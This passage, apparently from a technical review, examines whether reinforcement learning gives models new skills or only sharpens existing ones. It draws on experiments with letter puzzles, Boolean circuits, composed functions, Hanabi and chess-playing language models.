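Before RL, the network solved 10 of the 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, it solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Because the original network failed all 16,384 attempts at each of those two levels, its average success rate there was probably below one in 5,400. At that rate, it would solve a problem within 16 attempts about 0.3 percent of the time.

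This is strong evidence that the original network did not produce such solutions at a practical rate, although success within 16 attempts is a looser standard of reliability than success in one. The length limit also caused some of the original network's failures. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the hard problems in single steps, so RL added the ability to solve them in fewer steps.

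### Checking every step

The scores can't show whether the network learned valid shortcuts. A network that jumped straight to a random letter would be right once in 20 attempts on average, and would have a 56 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore compared every contraction with the rules and sorted them into four types.

| Type of step | Example | Explanation |
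|---|---|---|
| Single | *nd* → *q* | One rule from the training data |
| Sequential shortcut | *nds* → *a* | *nd* → *q*, then *qs* → *a* |
| Parallel shortcut | *ndiq* → *qs* | *nd* → *q* and *iq* → *s* at once |
| Invalid | *ndiq* → *b* | No series of contractions gives this result |

Early in RL, successful answers consisted mostly of single steps. Sequential shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel shortcuts came later. The network found new sequential shortcuts fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end it mostly reused ones it had already found. RL had combined rules from the training data into a stock of reusable shortcuts, none of which appeared in that data.

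### Why imitating successes stopped helping

The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only the network's own successful attempts. It improved faster than RL at first but leveled off, and the gap between the two was largest on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning explored enough to produce plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The RL algorithm was again GRPO. If *n* of the *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and some kind of step appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, the push towards that step is roughly proportional to

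√(*n*(*G* − *n*)) · [*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)].

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, then the fraction of successes containing the step minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the agent to imitate every step of the successful attempts, including the invalid one.

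With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the network in the same direction as RL. The two differ because rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies small samples, in which useless steps often accompany useful ones. Rejection fine-tuning also found some valid shortcuts, so when it serves as a control, a gap between it and RL is not by itself a sign of a new skill. The gap may reflect how well each method filters the network's attempts.

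### Chained steps mattered more than frequent ones

Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the original training data. Their program chose at random among the available steps, and raising a weight, ρ, made contractions more likely. With three expansions and one contraction available, all otherwise equally likely, the program contracts 25 percent of the time at ρ = 1 and 57 percent at ρ = 4. A higher ρ also produces longer runs of contractions.

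Networks trained at low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts during RL, while those trained at higher ρ developed more of them, and sooner. To find out whether the number of contractions or their arrangement was responsible, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. RL on a network trained on this dataset went much as it did at ρ = 1, so the training data had to contain contractions in succession, not just many of them.

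### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

In the letter puzzle, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model may only have memorized the strings that RL rewarded. A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning on examples first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. The gates had meaningless names, and the variable names changed with every problem. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

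Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one step too long, 20 that were two steps too long, 6 that were three too long and 4 that were four too long. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none relied on an invalid step.

The table shows how often the model correctly applied each shortcut in test circuits where the shortcut was available. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these shortcuts. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

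| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| *X* ⊕ (*Y* ⊕ *Y*) → *X* | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| *X* ∧ (*Y* ⊕ ¬*Y*) → *X* | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| *X* ∨ (*Y* ⊕ *Y*) → *X* | No | 7 of 9 |
| (*X* ∧ *Y*) ∨ *X* → *X* | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, part of the circuit is always true or always false, so it drops out. The model learned this idea through RL well enough to apply it to a case that training never required. The fourth needs a different idea, which the model never learned.

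The circuit experiment has less of the control that made the letter puzzle informative. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a great deal of text, probably including Boolean algebra. Once it had inferred what a meaningless gate name stood for, it may have used identities learned in that earlier training.

### What would carry over to games

These tasks are puzzles rather than games, with no opponent or hidden information, and a program can check every step exactly. Their shortcuts have no direct equivalent in most games because a player can't skip moves. In chess, for example, a five-move plan takes five turns however well the player knows it.

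The method could carry over, though. A StarCraft build order, the sequence in which a player makes buildings and units, consists of steps that a program can recognize in replays. A researcher could remove every replay that combines two particular steps, keep those that contain only one of them, and train a clone on what remains. If the combination appears after RL, the agent can't have copied it. The same would work for a tactical sequence in chess, such as a certain sacrifice followed by a certain checkmate. The Othello experiment that removed all games with one opening used this kind of control without RL. It showed that a network can generalize to cases its training data left out, so the researcher must also sample the clone before RL to check whether it already produces the combination.

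Steps would be harder to check in a game than in the letter puzzle. A game program blocks illegal moves, so the equivalent of an invalid step is an unsound move that the opponent fails to punish. A strong engine can detect many of these. Rejection fine-tuning would probably copy even more bad steps in games, because an agent can make dozens of poor moves in a long game and still win.

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) reports experiments with a game whose hidden rules sometimes combine simpler ones. Agents learned a combined rule much faster if they had first trained on its parts, and the order of the parts made a difference. Training only on unrelated rules generally slowed them down. A study of build orders could likewise compare a clone that has seen the relevant parts with one that has seen an equal amount of unrelated play.

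### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. They taught Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to predict the result of each function by itself. Next, they used RL to train the model on problems that applied two functions in a row. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

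RL on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from about 5 to 30 percent, and on four-function problems from about 1 to 15 percent. RL on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached 15 percent on new two-function problems, compared with 64 percent for RL, and never exceeded 2.6 percent on three-function problems.

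RL also changed the model's errors. Before RL, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. On five-function problems, RL's advantage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, whereas sharpening alone would have made the advantage shrink.

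These results are good evidence that RL taught the model to combine functions more generally, because the model succeeded with other functions and longer chains. But some of the gain may be sharpening, particularly on three-function problems, where the success rate was already 5 percent before RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama had learned from a large body of text before the experiment, and RL may have amplified ways of combining steps that the model learned from that text. Computer code, for instance, contains many nested functions.

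### When knowing the parts is not enough

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using arithmetic problems with scrambled number names. Some problems had several parts, each using the answer to the one before. If the model had imitated solutions to two-part problems, RL taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. If it had imitated only one-part problems, RL on the longer problems brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts.

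The two studies may differ mainly in how often the model earned a reward. Yuan's model already solved a few three-function problems, so it almost certainly succeeded on some of the easier two-function problems used for RL. Krishnamurthy's model went straight from single problems to chains of three or more, and may never have solved a chain.

An experiment in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) supports this explanation. Qu taught three small language models to rotate a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit, but never to do both in one problem. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that required both, and none succeeded. RL did not improve two of the models, but it raised the third model, Gemma, to a single-attempt success rate of 48 percent. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Its success rate may therefore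 have been as low as one in 20,000, and at that rate the 9,600 test attempts could easily have produced no successes.

Models that had imitated 100 examples of combined problems improved under RL in all three cases, provided they also knew both operations. As in Cai and colleagues' experiment with worked solutions, a few demonstrations were enough for RL to start improving the models.

Practicing the parts separately seems to help much less than practicing them in sequence. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran RL either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. RL on sequences preserved or improved performance on single operations, but RL on single operations did little for sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. One reason is that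 errors compound over a sequence. Another is that the model has to work from states it rarely sees when practicing single operations.

### Whether a new combination counts as a new skill

Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. They cite research on human learning in which combining known steps into a larger procedure is central to acquiring a skill. A chess player who knows how the pieces move still has to learn how to checkmate with a king and rook. Under this view, testing a clone's abilities separately will underestimate what RL can produce, so evaluators also need to test combinations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) takes a similar view but argues that RL creates such skills only if the model has already learned the parts.

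When a model gets better at combining what it has learned, Krishnamurthy and colleagues count that as an improvement to a pattern it already had. They saw no entirely new patterns emerge in their experiments. In one experiment, models had imitated two ways of solving equations, working forwards or backwards, and chose between them at random. RL quickly taught them which to use for each type of problem, and accuracy rose above 95 percent. Models that had imitated only one method leveled off at 50 to 60 percent. If this is typical, a game agent would gain more from RL if it first imitated more varied play.

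Taken too far, the first answer would make nearly every change in play a new skill, and the second would rule out new skills altogether. The working definition avoids both problems because it is based on how often the clone produced the whole behavior, whatever its parts. By that standard, choosing between two familiar methods was sharpening, while the shortcuts that solved levels 4 and 5 of the letter puzzle were new if success within 16 attempts counts as reliable.

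Knowing the parts still helps predict what RL can reach, but testing each part alone can mislead. Some of Qu's models learned to add three to the first digit only from examples that combined that step with rotation. They used it correctly within some longer solutions, yet almost always failed when a problem required that step alone. A clone might likewise have learned a tactic only as part of a familiar attack and fail an exercise that isolates it.

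### Transfer to other versions of the task

An agent that has learned a general skill should be able to use it when the task looks different. Researchers have tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on limited hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of presenting the game to a language model. One gives only basic information, another adds a list of what each card could still be, and the third makes the model track those possibilities itself.

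*Playing with Fire*, another study from 2026, also used three versions of Hanabi that differ in how much they reveal and how much reasoning they require. RL greatly improved a 4-billion-parameter model on the versions it trained on, but the model failed on one it had not trained on, which required basic knowledge of the game. More RL on one version could also make it worse at another it had trained on earlier. A 120-billion-parameter model, which started with more knowledge of Hanabi, improved on all the versions left out of its training.

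The smaller model's failure suggests that RL taught it to play well only when information comes in a particular form, which could still be a new but narrow skill. The larger model's success does not clearly show a new skill, because sharpening a general ability it already had would also help on every version. The comparison suggests that what a model knows before RL affects how widely its gains transfer, but the models also differ in size, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference in transfer.

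RL can train an agent on one version of a task without harming its performance on others. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) trained agents through different harnesses, where a harness is the software that presents a task to a model and carries out its actions. RL with one harness did not significantly reduce performance with the others, but imitation with one harness interfered with performance with the others.

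Training can also make later learning easier without transferring directly, and a test that only checks for immediate transfer would not detect this. In the Hanabi study, the smaller model practiced working out what each player could know about the cards. This did not immediately help it on other versions of the game, but when later training rewarded both tracking the cards and rating moves, the model needed about half as many steps to reach the original model's reward level. With eight attempts at each hard logic problem outside Hanabi, its success rate also rose from 15 to 37 percent, and then to 61 percent after RL on the game itself.

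For a game agent, a researcher could hold out some maps or starting positions during RL and calculate

(RL policy's score − clone's score on held-out versions) / (RL policy's score − clone's score on trained versions).

A ratio near 1 means the gain is general, and a ratio near 0 means it is tied to the training conditions. The ratio does not show whether the skill is new, which still depends on how often the clone succeeds over many attempts at the held-out versions.

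## The tests applied together to language models that play chess

In a July 2026 study, Shen and colleagues ran several of these tests on a single family of chess-playing language models, ranging from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally trained on puzzles with RL.

### From human games to puzzles

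In the first stage, behavior cloning, the models learned to predict the next move in blitz and rapid Lichess games between players rated from 800 to 3000. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination square, and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. The researchers removed every game containing a position from the later training or test puzzles, so the models can't have memorized the answers from recorded games.

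The models were then fine-tuned on 33,000 Lichess puzzles. For each puzzle, a game clone with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations of each. A program wrote these lines one after another as a "reasoning trace", followed by the line that the Stockfish engine rated best. The models learned to produce both the trace, which consists entirely of chess moves, and the answer.

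The last stage was RL with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model played every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. By the limit given earlier (gain in reward divided by the weight), this allows a distance of up to 1,000 nats, so the penalty hardly restricted the policy.

The test set has 1,480 puzzles in five bins of increasing difficulty, from B1 (rated 800 to 1200) to B5 (rated above 2400).

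### A starting point that is more than a clone

The tests compare the RL policy with the fine-tuned model, not with the clone of human games, and this affects which stage of training appears to have taught a skill. Suppose the game clone finds a certain sacrifice in 0.1 percent of attempts, fine-tuning raises this to 10 percent, and RL raises it to 80 percent. RL then sharpened something the fine-tuned model already did fairly often. The sacrifice may well be a new skill relative to the game clone, but the model was finding it 100 times as often as the clone before RL began.

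Fine-tuning also did some of the reweighting before RL began. Stockfish chose the fine-tuning answers from lines that a clone had proposed, so RL started from a policy that had already learned to imitate the results of best-of-*n* selection with a strong judge. The smaller models also imitated a larger clone's lines, so their fine-tuning data could contain moves that their own game clones rarely played.

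In other ways, the starting point for RL was weaker than it could have been. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the answers alone, without traces, and these did better with one attempt per puzzle. At the larger sizes, the models that wrote traces did better with 16 attempts, so the researchers chose them for RL. Some of RL's later gain in single attempts may therefore have made up for what the models lost by writing traces. One problem with the trace format is that the model has to predict the opponent's replies. When the researchers replaced its predictions with the correct replies, it solved more puzzles in one attempt.

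Fine-tuning also used longer sequences than the first stage, but an adjustment to the models' position encoding was left inactive by mistake, so the models had to learn to handle the extra length. Fine-tuned models scored higher with the adjustment, especially the small ones. RL may have made up some of this loss too.

Comparing the RL policy with the game clone and with the model fine-tuned on answers alone would help separate these effects. If the RL policy's advantage over the answer-only model is much smaller than its advantage over the trace-writing model, much of the gain from RL came from making the traces useful.

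### One attempt and sixteen

Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, starting from different amounts of imitation. Pass@1 rose in all the runs and kept rising with more RL. Pass@16 rose sharply and then slowly in the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters. In the models with 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, it stayed nearly flat, and in some runs it fell slightly.

The larger models had plenty of room to improve through RL. According to *Chess-SFT-Models*, the research group pavelslab-nyu's page of fine-tuned models, the 50-million-parameter model that had imitated 4.6 billion tokens of games (over a billion moves) solved 18.4 percent of puzzles in one attempt and 60.9 percent within 16, leaving 39 percent unsolved. If it had had an 18.4 percent chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved 96 percent within 16. It must therefore have solved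 some puzzles often and others almost never.

More imitation did raise pass@16. Among the fine-tuned models of this size, it was 9.4 percent after 0.23 billion tokens of games and 68.3 percent after 41 billion.

By themselves, the flat curves suggest sharpening, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments with mathematics. But pass@16 allows too few attempts to distinguish well between a puzzle the model rarely solves and one it can't solve in practice. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would solve it within 16 attempts only 15 percent of the time.

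It is unclear why the smallest model was an exception. Its traces included more distinct candidate moves as RL went on, which Shen and colleagues suggest may explain the rise. The fault in the position encoding could also be the cause, because it harmed small models the most.

### How much a single exponent explains

To test for simple reweighting, the researchers needed the probability of each legal move. These probabilities are harder to calculate than an ordinary clone's because the model's choice depends on the trace it writes first. They sampled 128 traces per puzzle, calculated the move probabilities after each one, and averaged them. They then applied both fits described earlier, the power transform and the regression on centered log-probabilities, to the 50-million-parameter model trained on 4.6 billion tokens.

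After 750 steps of RL, the best exponent was 1.35, which would change probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent only modestly, to about 68, 26 and 6 percent. The regression gave a slope of 1.13 with an *R*² of 0.56. The exponent and the slope are both above 1, so RL sharpened the policy on average.

However, sharpening the fine-tuned model by a single exponent removed only about 17 percent of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between it and the RL policy. This measure is the average KL divergence of two policies from the midpoint between them. The slopes also varied widely between positions.

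The 17 percent may be a slight underestimate, because the researchers chose the exponent that minimized KL divergence and then scored it with a different measure. Part of the much higher *R*² of 0.56 probably comes from both policies giving most legal moves a low probability.

A bigger limitation is that the transform acts on the averaged move probabilities. Lowering the model's sampling temperature would also change which traces it writes, and so could change its favorite move. Measuring the fine-tuned model's pass@1 at several temperatures would be a useful extra control, and might explain more than 17 percent of the change.

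### Amplification, tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification

Shen and colleagues then sorted the positions by whether the correct move was among the model's three most probable moves before and after RL.

| Category | Correct move before RL | Correct move after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | In the top three | In the top three, with a higher probability |
| Tail discovery | Outside the top three, below 5% | In the top three |
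| Top-*k* correction | Outside the top three, at least 5% | In the top three |
| Ground-truth regression | In the top three | Outside the top three |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Outside the top three | Still outside, while the model's original favorite gains probability and stays in the top three |

Everything else went into a sixth category. Amplification dominated on the easiest puzzles. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both became more common as the puzzles got harder. RL was therefore making the model more likely to choose correct moves that it rarely chose after fine-tuning, but also more confident in some of its mistakes.

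These categories do not exactly match the distinction between sharpening and new skill. Amplification includes a correct move that rises from third place at 10 percent to first place at 70 percent. No power transform could produce that change, but it still counts as sharpening under the working definition. Tail discovery includes a move that rises from fourth place at 4 percent to third place at 6 percent, which would hardly affect play. Because the categories describe changes in rank, reporting how much the probabilities change would also help.

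The test puzzles were not part of RL training, so if the correct move became more likely in a test position, the model can't have learned it by trying it there and being rewarded. It must have generalized from other puzzles. This makes tail discovery more interesting than finding a single move by chance, because RL evidently taught the model something that applies to new positions.

Generalization may also explain wrong-mode amplification. About 70 percent of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest bins. If a certain kind of check or capture usually wins in easy puzzles, RL will make the model more likely to play it in all puzzles, including hard ones where it fails. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a puzzle it fails in all eight attempts, so the hardest puzzles do little to correct this.

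The rise in tail discovery on B5 puzzles might have come from practice on harder puzzles rather than from RL itself. The fine-tuning puzzles were all rated 2400 or lower, while the RL set included some from B5, so the models first practiced on puzzles this hard during RL. Fine-tuning another copy on solutions to the same hard puzzles would show whether the improvement required RL.

### A queen move in a hard puzzle

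In one B5 puzzle, the correct first move had almost no probability at the start of RL but became the model's first choice over the first 750 steps. That move takes a piece from b6 to e3, and a rival move takes the same piece from b6 to b4. The piece must be a queen, since it can move both diagonally and straight down the board.

A power transform with an exponent above 1 would have made this move even rarer. In this position, RL must have changed the model's ranking, either by putting better lines in its traces or by changing which line it chose after writing them. The fine-tuned model's traces could help show which. If they often included the queen move but the model then picked another move, it was already considering the right move and RL improved its selection. If they almost never included the queen move, RL also changed what the model considered.

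The wrong queen move to b4 kept a substantial share of the probability. Shen and colleagues describe this as wrong-mode amplification, but the position counts only as tail discovery under their formal definition, because the correct move entered the top three. A position can evidently show some of both effects, but the categories record only one.

### What the 5 percent threshold counts as rare

A move with a probability of 4 percent counts as a "tail" move if it is outside the top three. Such a move has a 48 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, although the word "tail" suggests that the model would almost never find it. The table shows how often moves with different starting probabilities would appear as the first move.

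| Starting probability | Within 16 samples | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Tail discovery combines all four rows. With a budget of 100 attempts, raising a move's probability from 4 percent to 50 percent is sharpening, while raising it from 0.01 percent to 50 percent is good evidence of a new skill, at least for that single move. The total share of tail discoveries does not show how many were of each kind.

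RL also had a good chance to reinforce a 4 percent move. Each training step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so after 750 steps the model had made about 25 attempts at each training puzzle. The chance that it played a 4 percent move at least once in those attempts was 64 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent for a 0.01 percent move. Moves that rare could become common only if the model learned from other positions or if their probability first rose for another reason.

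Splitting the category at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent would make it much more informative but would require more traces. If the model plays a move only after a kind of trace that it writes once in 500 attempts, a sample of 128 traces would miss that kind 77 percent of the time, and the move would seem to have almost no probability. 128 traces are enough for a threshold of 5 percent but not for one of 0.1 percent.

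Other researchers could do this work with the published models. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* provides 680 checkpoints from 28 RL runs, including 20 from the model used for the power-transform fits. With the matching game clones and fine-tuned models, which are available, they could also compare the RL policies with the original clones and give every model 1,000 attempts.

### Why tail discovery and flat pass@16 are compatible

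Pass@16 can stay flat even when RL brings out moves the model almost never played before, because losses on some puzzles can cancel gains on others. In this hypothetical test of 100 one-move puzzles, RL has three effects.

| Puzzles | Chance of the correct move, before and after RL | Expected number solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with amplification | 40% → 75% | 60 → 60 |
| 15 with tail discovery | 4% → 30% | 7 → 15 |
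| 25 with wrong-mode amplification | 4% → 1% | 12 → 4 |
| All 100 | 26% → 50% | 79 → 79 |

Pass@1 almost doubles, but pass@16 does not change. Most of the gain in pass@1 comes from puzzles that the model could already solve within 16 attempts. The 15 discoveries add only about eight solved puzzles, because the model would already have found about half of these moves by luck, and the stronger mistakes remove about eight. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results and suggest that reducing wrong-mode amplification is the way to improve pass@*k*.

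The overall pass@16 scores leave out the hardest puzzles, B5, because the models rarely solved them. The analysis of individual moves includes B5, where tail discovery was relatively common. Discoveries on those puzzles therefore can't raise pass@16, which makes discovery even less visible in that score.

The second is that pass@16 counts only complete solutions, while the categories apply to single moves. If the model has a 4 percent chance of playing the correct first move and a 30 percent chance of playing each of the next two, it solves the puzzle in 0.36 percent of attempts. Raising the chance of the first move to 40 percent increases this tenfold, to 3.6 percent, but the model would still fail all 16 attempts more than half the time.

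The traces suggest that this problem is real. During RL, the models considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead. Stockfish rated their candidate moves more highly, and the models got better at choosing the best candidate they had written down. Their traces also became more likely to include the start of the correct solution, but the gain shrank quickly with each further move. After 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained all of the solution's first four moves. RL improved the models' choice of moves much more than their ability to calculate long lines.

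### RL on models that know little chess

RL may achieve much less when the starting model has seen little chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three general language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the board and a list of legal moves. One version of RL rewarded only the correct move. Another rewarded each move according to its chance of winning, as estimated by a separate chess network that solves 95.4 percent of puzzles.

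The graded reward usually worked better. With the simple reward, two of the three models failed completely. One would expect this from GRPO when nearly every attempt in a group is wrong, since a graded reward still gives a poor move a higher score than a terrible one. But even the best runs leveled off at solving about 25 to 30 percent of puzzles, compared with 66.5 percent for a chess model rated around 1800.

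Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model before starting RL. The models' reasoning traces became more thorough, but the plateau remained, and one model did worse than before. The researchers suspected that the models lacked basic chess knowledge. They asked the original models to write out the board after one to five moves, and none ever got it right. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions were correct 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

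These results support the suspicion but do not prove it. Writing out a whole board is a demanding test because a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. The Othello experiments also showed that a network can hold information about a board that it never writes down. A probe would be a fairer test of whether the models kept track of the pieces. The stronger test would be to teach the same models more chess and then repeat RL.

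Shen's models come close to providing this test, since they learned from far more chess. pavelslab-nyu lists a 680-million-parameter model that solved 43.4 percent of its puzzles in one attempt before any RL. The puzzle sets and rules differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but this much smaller model, with its extensive chess training, did at least respectably by comparison. Chess knowledge seems to have mattered more here than model size.

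### Measurements before RL that predicted the result

Like Hwang's team, Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model, in their case one with 7 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned it on chess data before RL. In their main comparisons, they fine-tuned each version on 15 million tokens of a different mixture of data, then trained it with RL on 8,000 examples. The tasks were to play a good move, pick the best or worst of five moves, and list a piece's legal moves.

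The most useful datasets contained little prose. One trained the model to name the best move immediately, and another trained it to predict a best line of four to six moves, counting both sides, and how that line would change the evaluation. Explanations of how a chess engine searches were less useful by themselves, although small amounts of varied data helped. After larger training runs on the best mixtures, the model outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several tasks. This fits the idea that Hwang's models needed more chess knowledge, though Dionisopoulos's team changed several other things too.

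Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's test scores, its rate of hallucinations (false statements about the board, for example) and the quality of its reasoning all helped to predict its performance after RL. RL also shifted the models towards better moves and reduced hallucinations as a side effect.

The two best kinds of data led to similar strength but different behavior. After training on single best moves, RL was less stable and produced reasoning that did not match the chosen move, whereas after training on whole lines the reasoning stayed consistent with the move. Reading a model's traces may therefore be an unreliable way to find out what RL taught it, because a better trace may have little to do with better play if the trace does not determine the move.

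### Dependence on the starting model

Shen and colleagues measured how strongly the outcome of RL depended on earlier imitation, using the clone's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts moves in human games it has not seen. Across 36 runs, a lower loss went with a higher pass@1 after RL, and the rank correlation reached 0.99 for large amounts of RL. A formula fitted to the other 35 runs predicted each run's scores with a typical error of one percentage point. Models that had imitated more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A small experiment with mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

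A model that learns new skills by combining old ones still depends on its starting point. In the letter puzzle, for example, the network developed shortcuts only if its training data had contained enough contractions in a row. So dependence on the clone doesn't show that RL merely sharpened what the clone had learned. A better clone also earns rewards sooner. Suppose a correct move has a probability of 0.5 percent in one clone and 0.05 percent in another. In 25 attempts, the first clone plays it at least once 12 percent of the time and the second only 1 percent. The first will probably learn faster, even though 16 samples from either clone would usually not include the move.

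Sharpening would produce the same pattern. The gap between pass@16 and pass@1 roughly measures how much a model could gain by doing reliably what it already does sometimes. In pavelslab-nyu's figures for the fine-tuned 50-million-parameter models, this gap is 8 percentage points after 0.23 billion tokens of games and 47 points after 41 billion. Models that had seen more chess thus had both more to sharpen and more parts to combine, so their faster improvement is consistent with either explanation.

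A curve based on the clone's loss also explained 98 percent of the variation in the fitted pass@1 scores after extensive RL, but 70 percent of the variation in the scores before RL. This may mean that the fine-tuned models had competence that their scores before RL did not show. The trace format and the fault in the position encoding could also have distorted those scores.

The dependence does show that RL did not make up for weak imitation in these experiments. If RL had supplied most of the skill, models with poor starting points should eventually have caught up. Shen and colleagues estimated where pass@1 would level off for ten versions of their 20-million-parameter model, the only size with long enough runs. The estimates ranged from 12 to 47 percent, and versions with lower loss generally had higher limits. This result applies to RL on a fixed set of puzzles with an all-or-nothing reward,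 not to self-play with search, as in AlphaZero.
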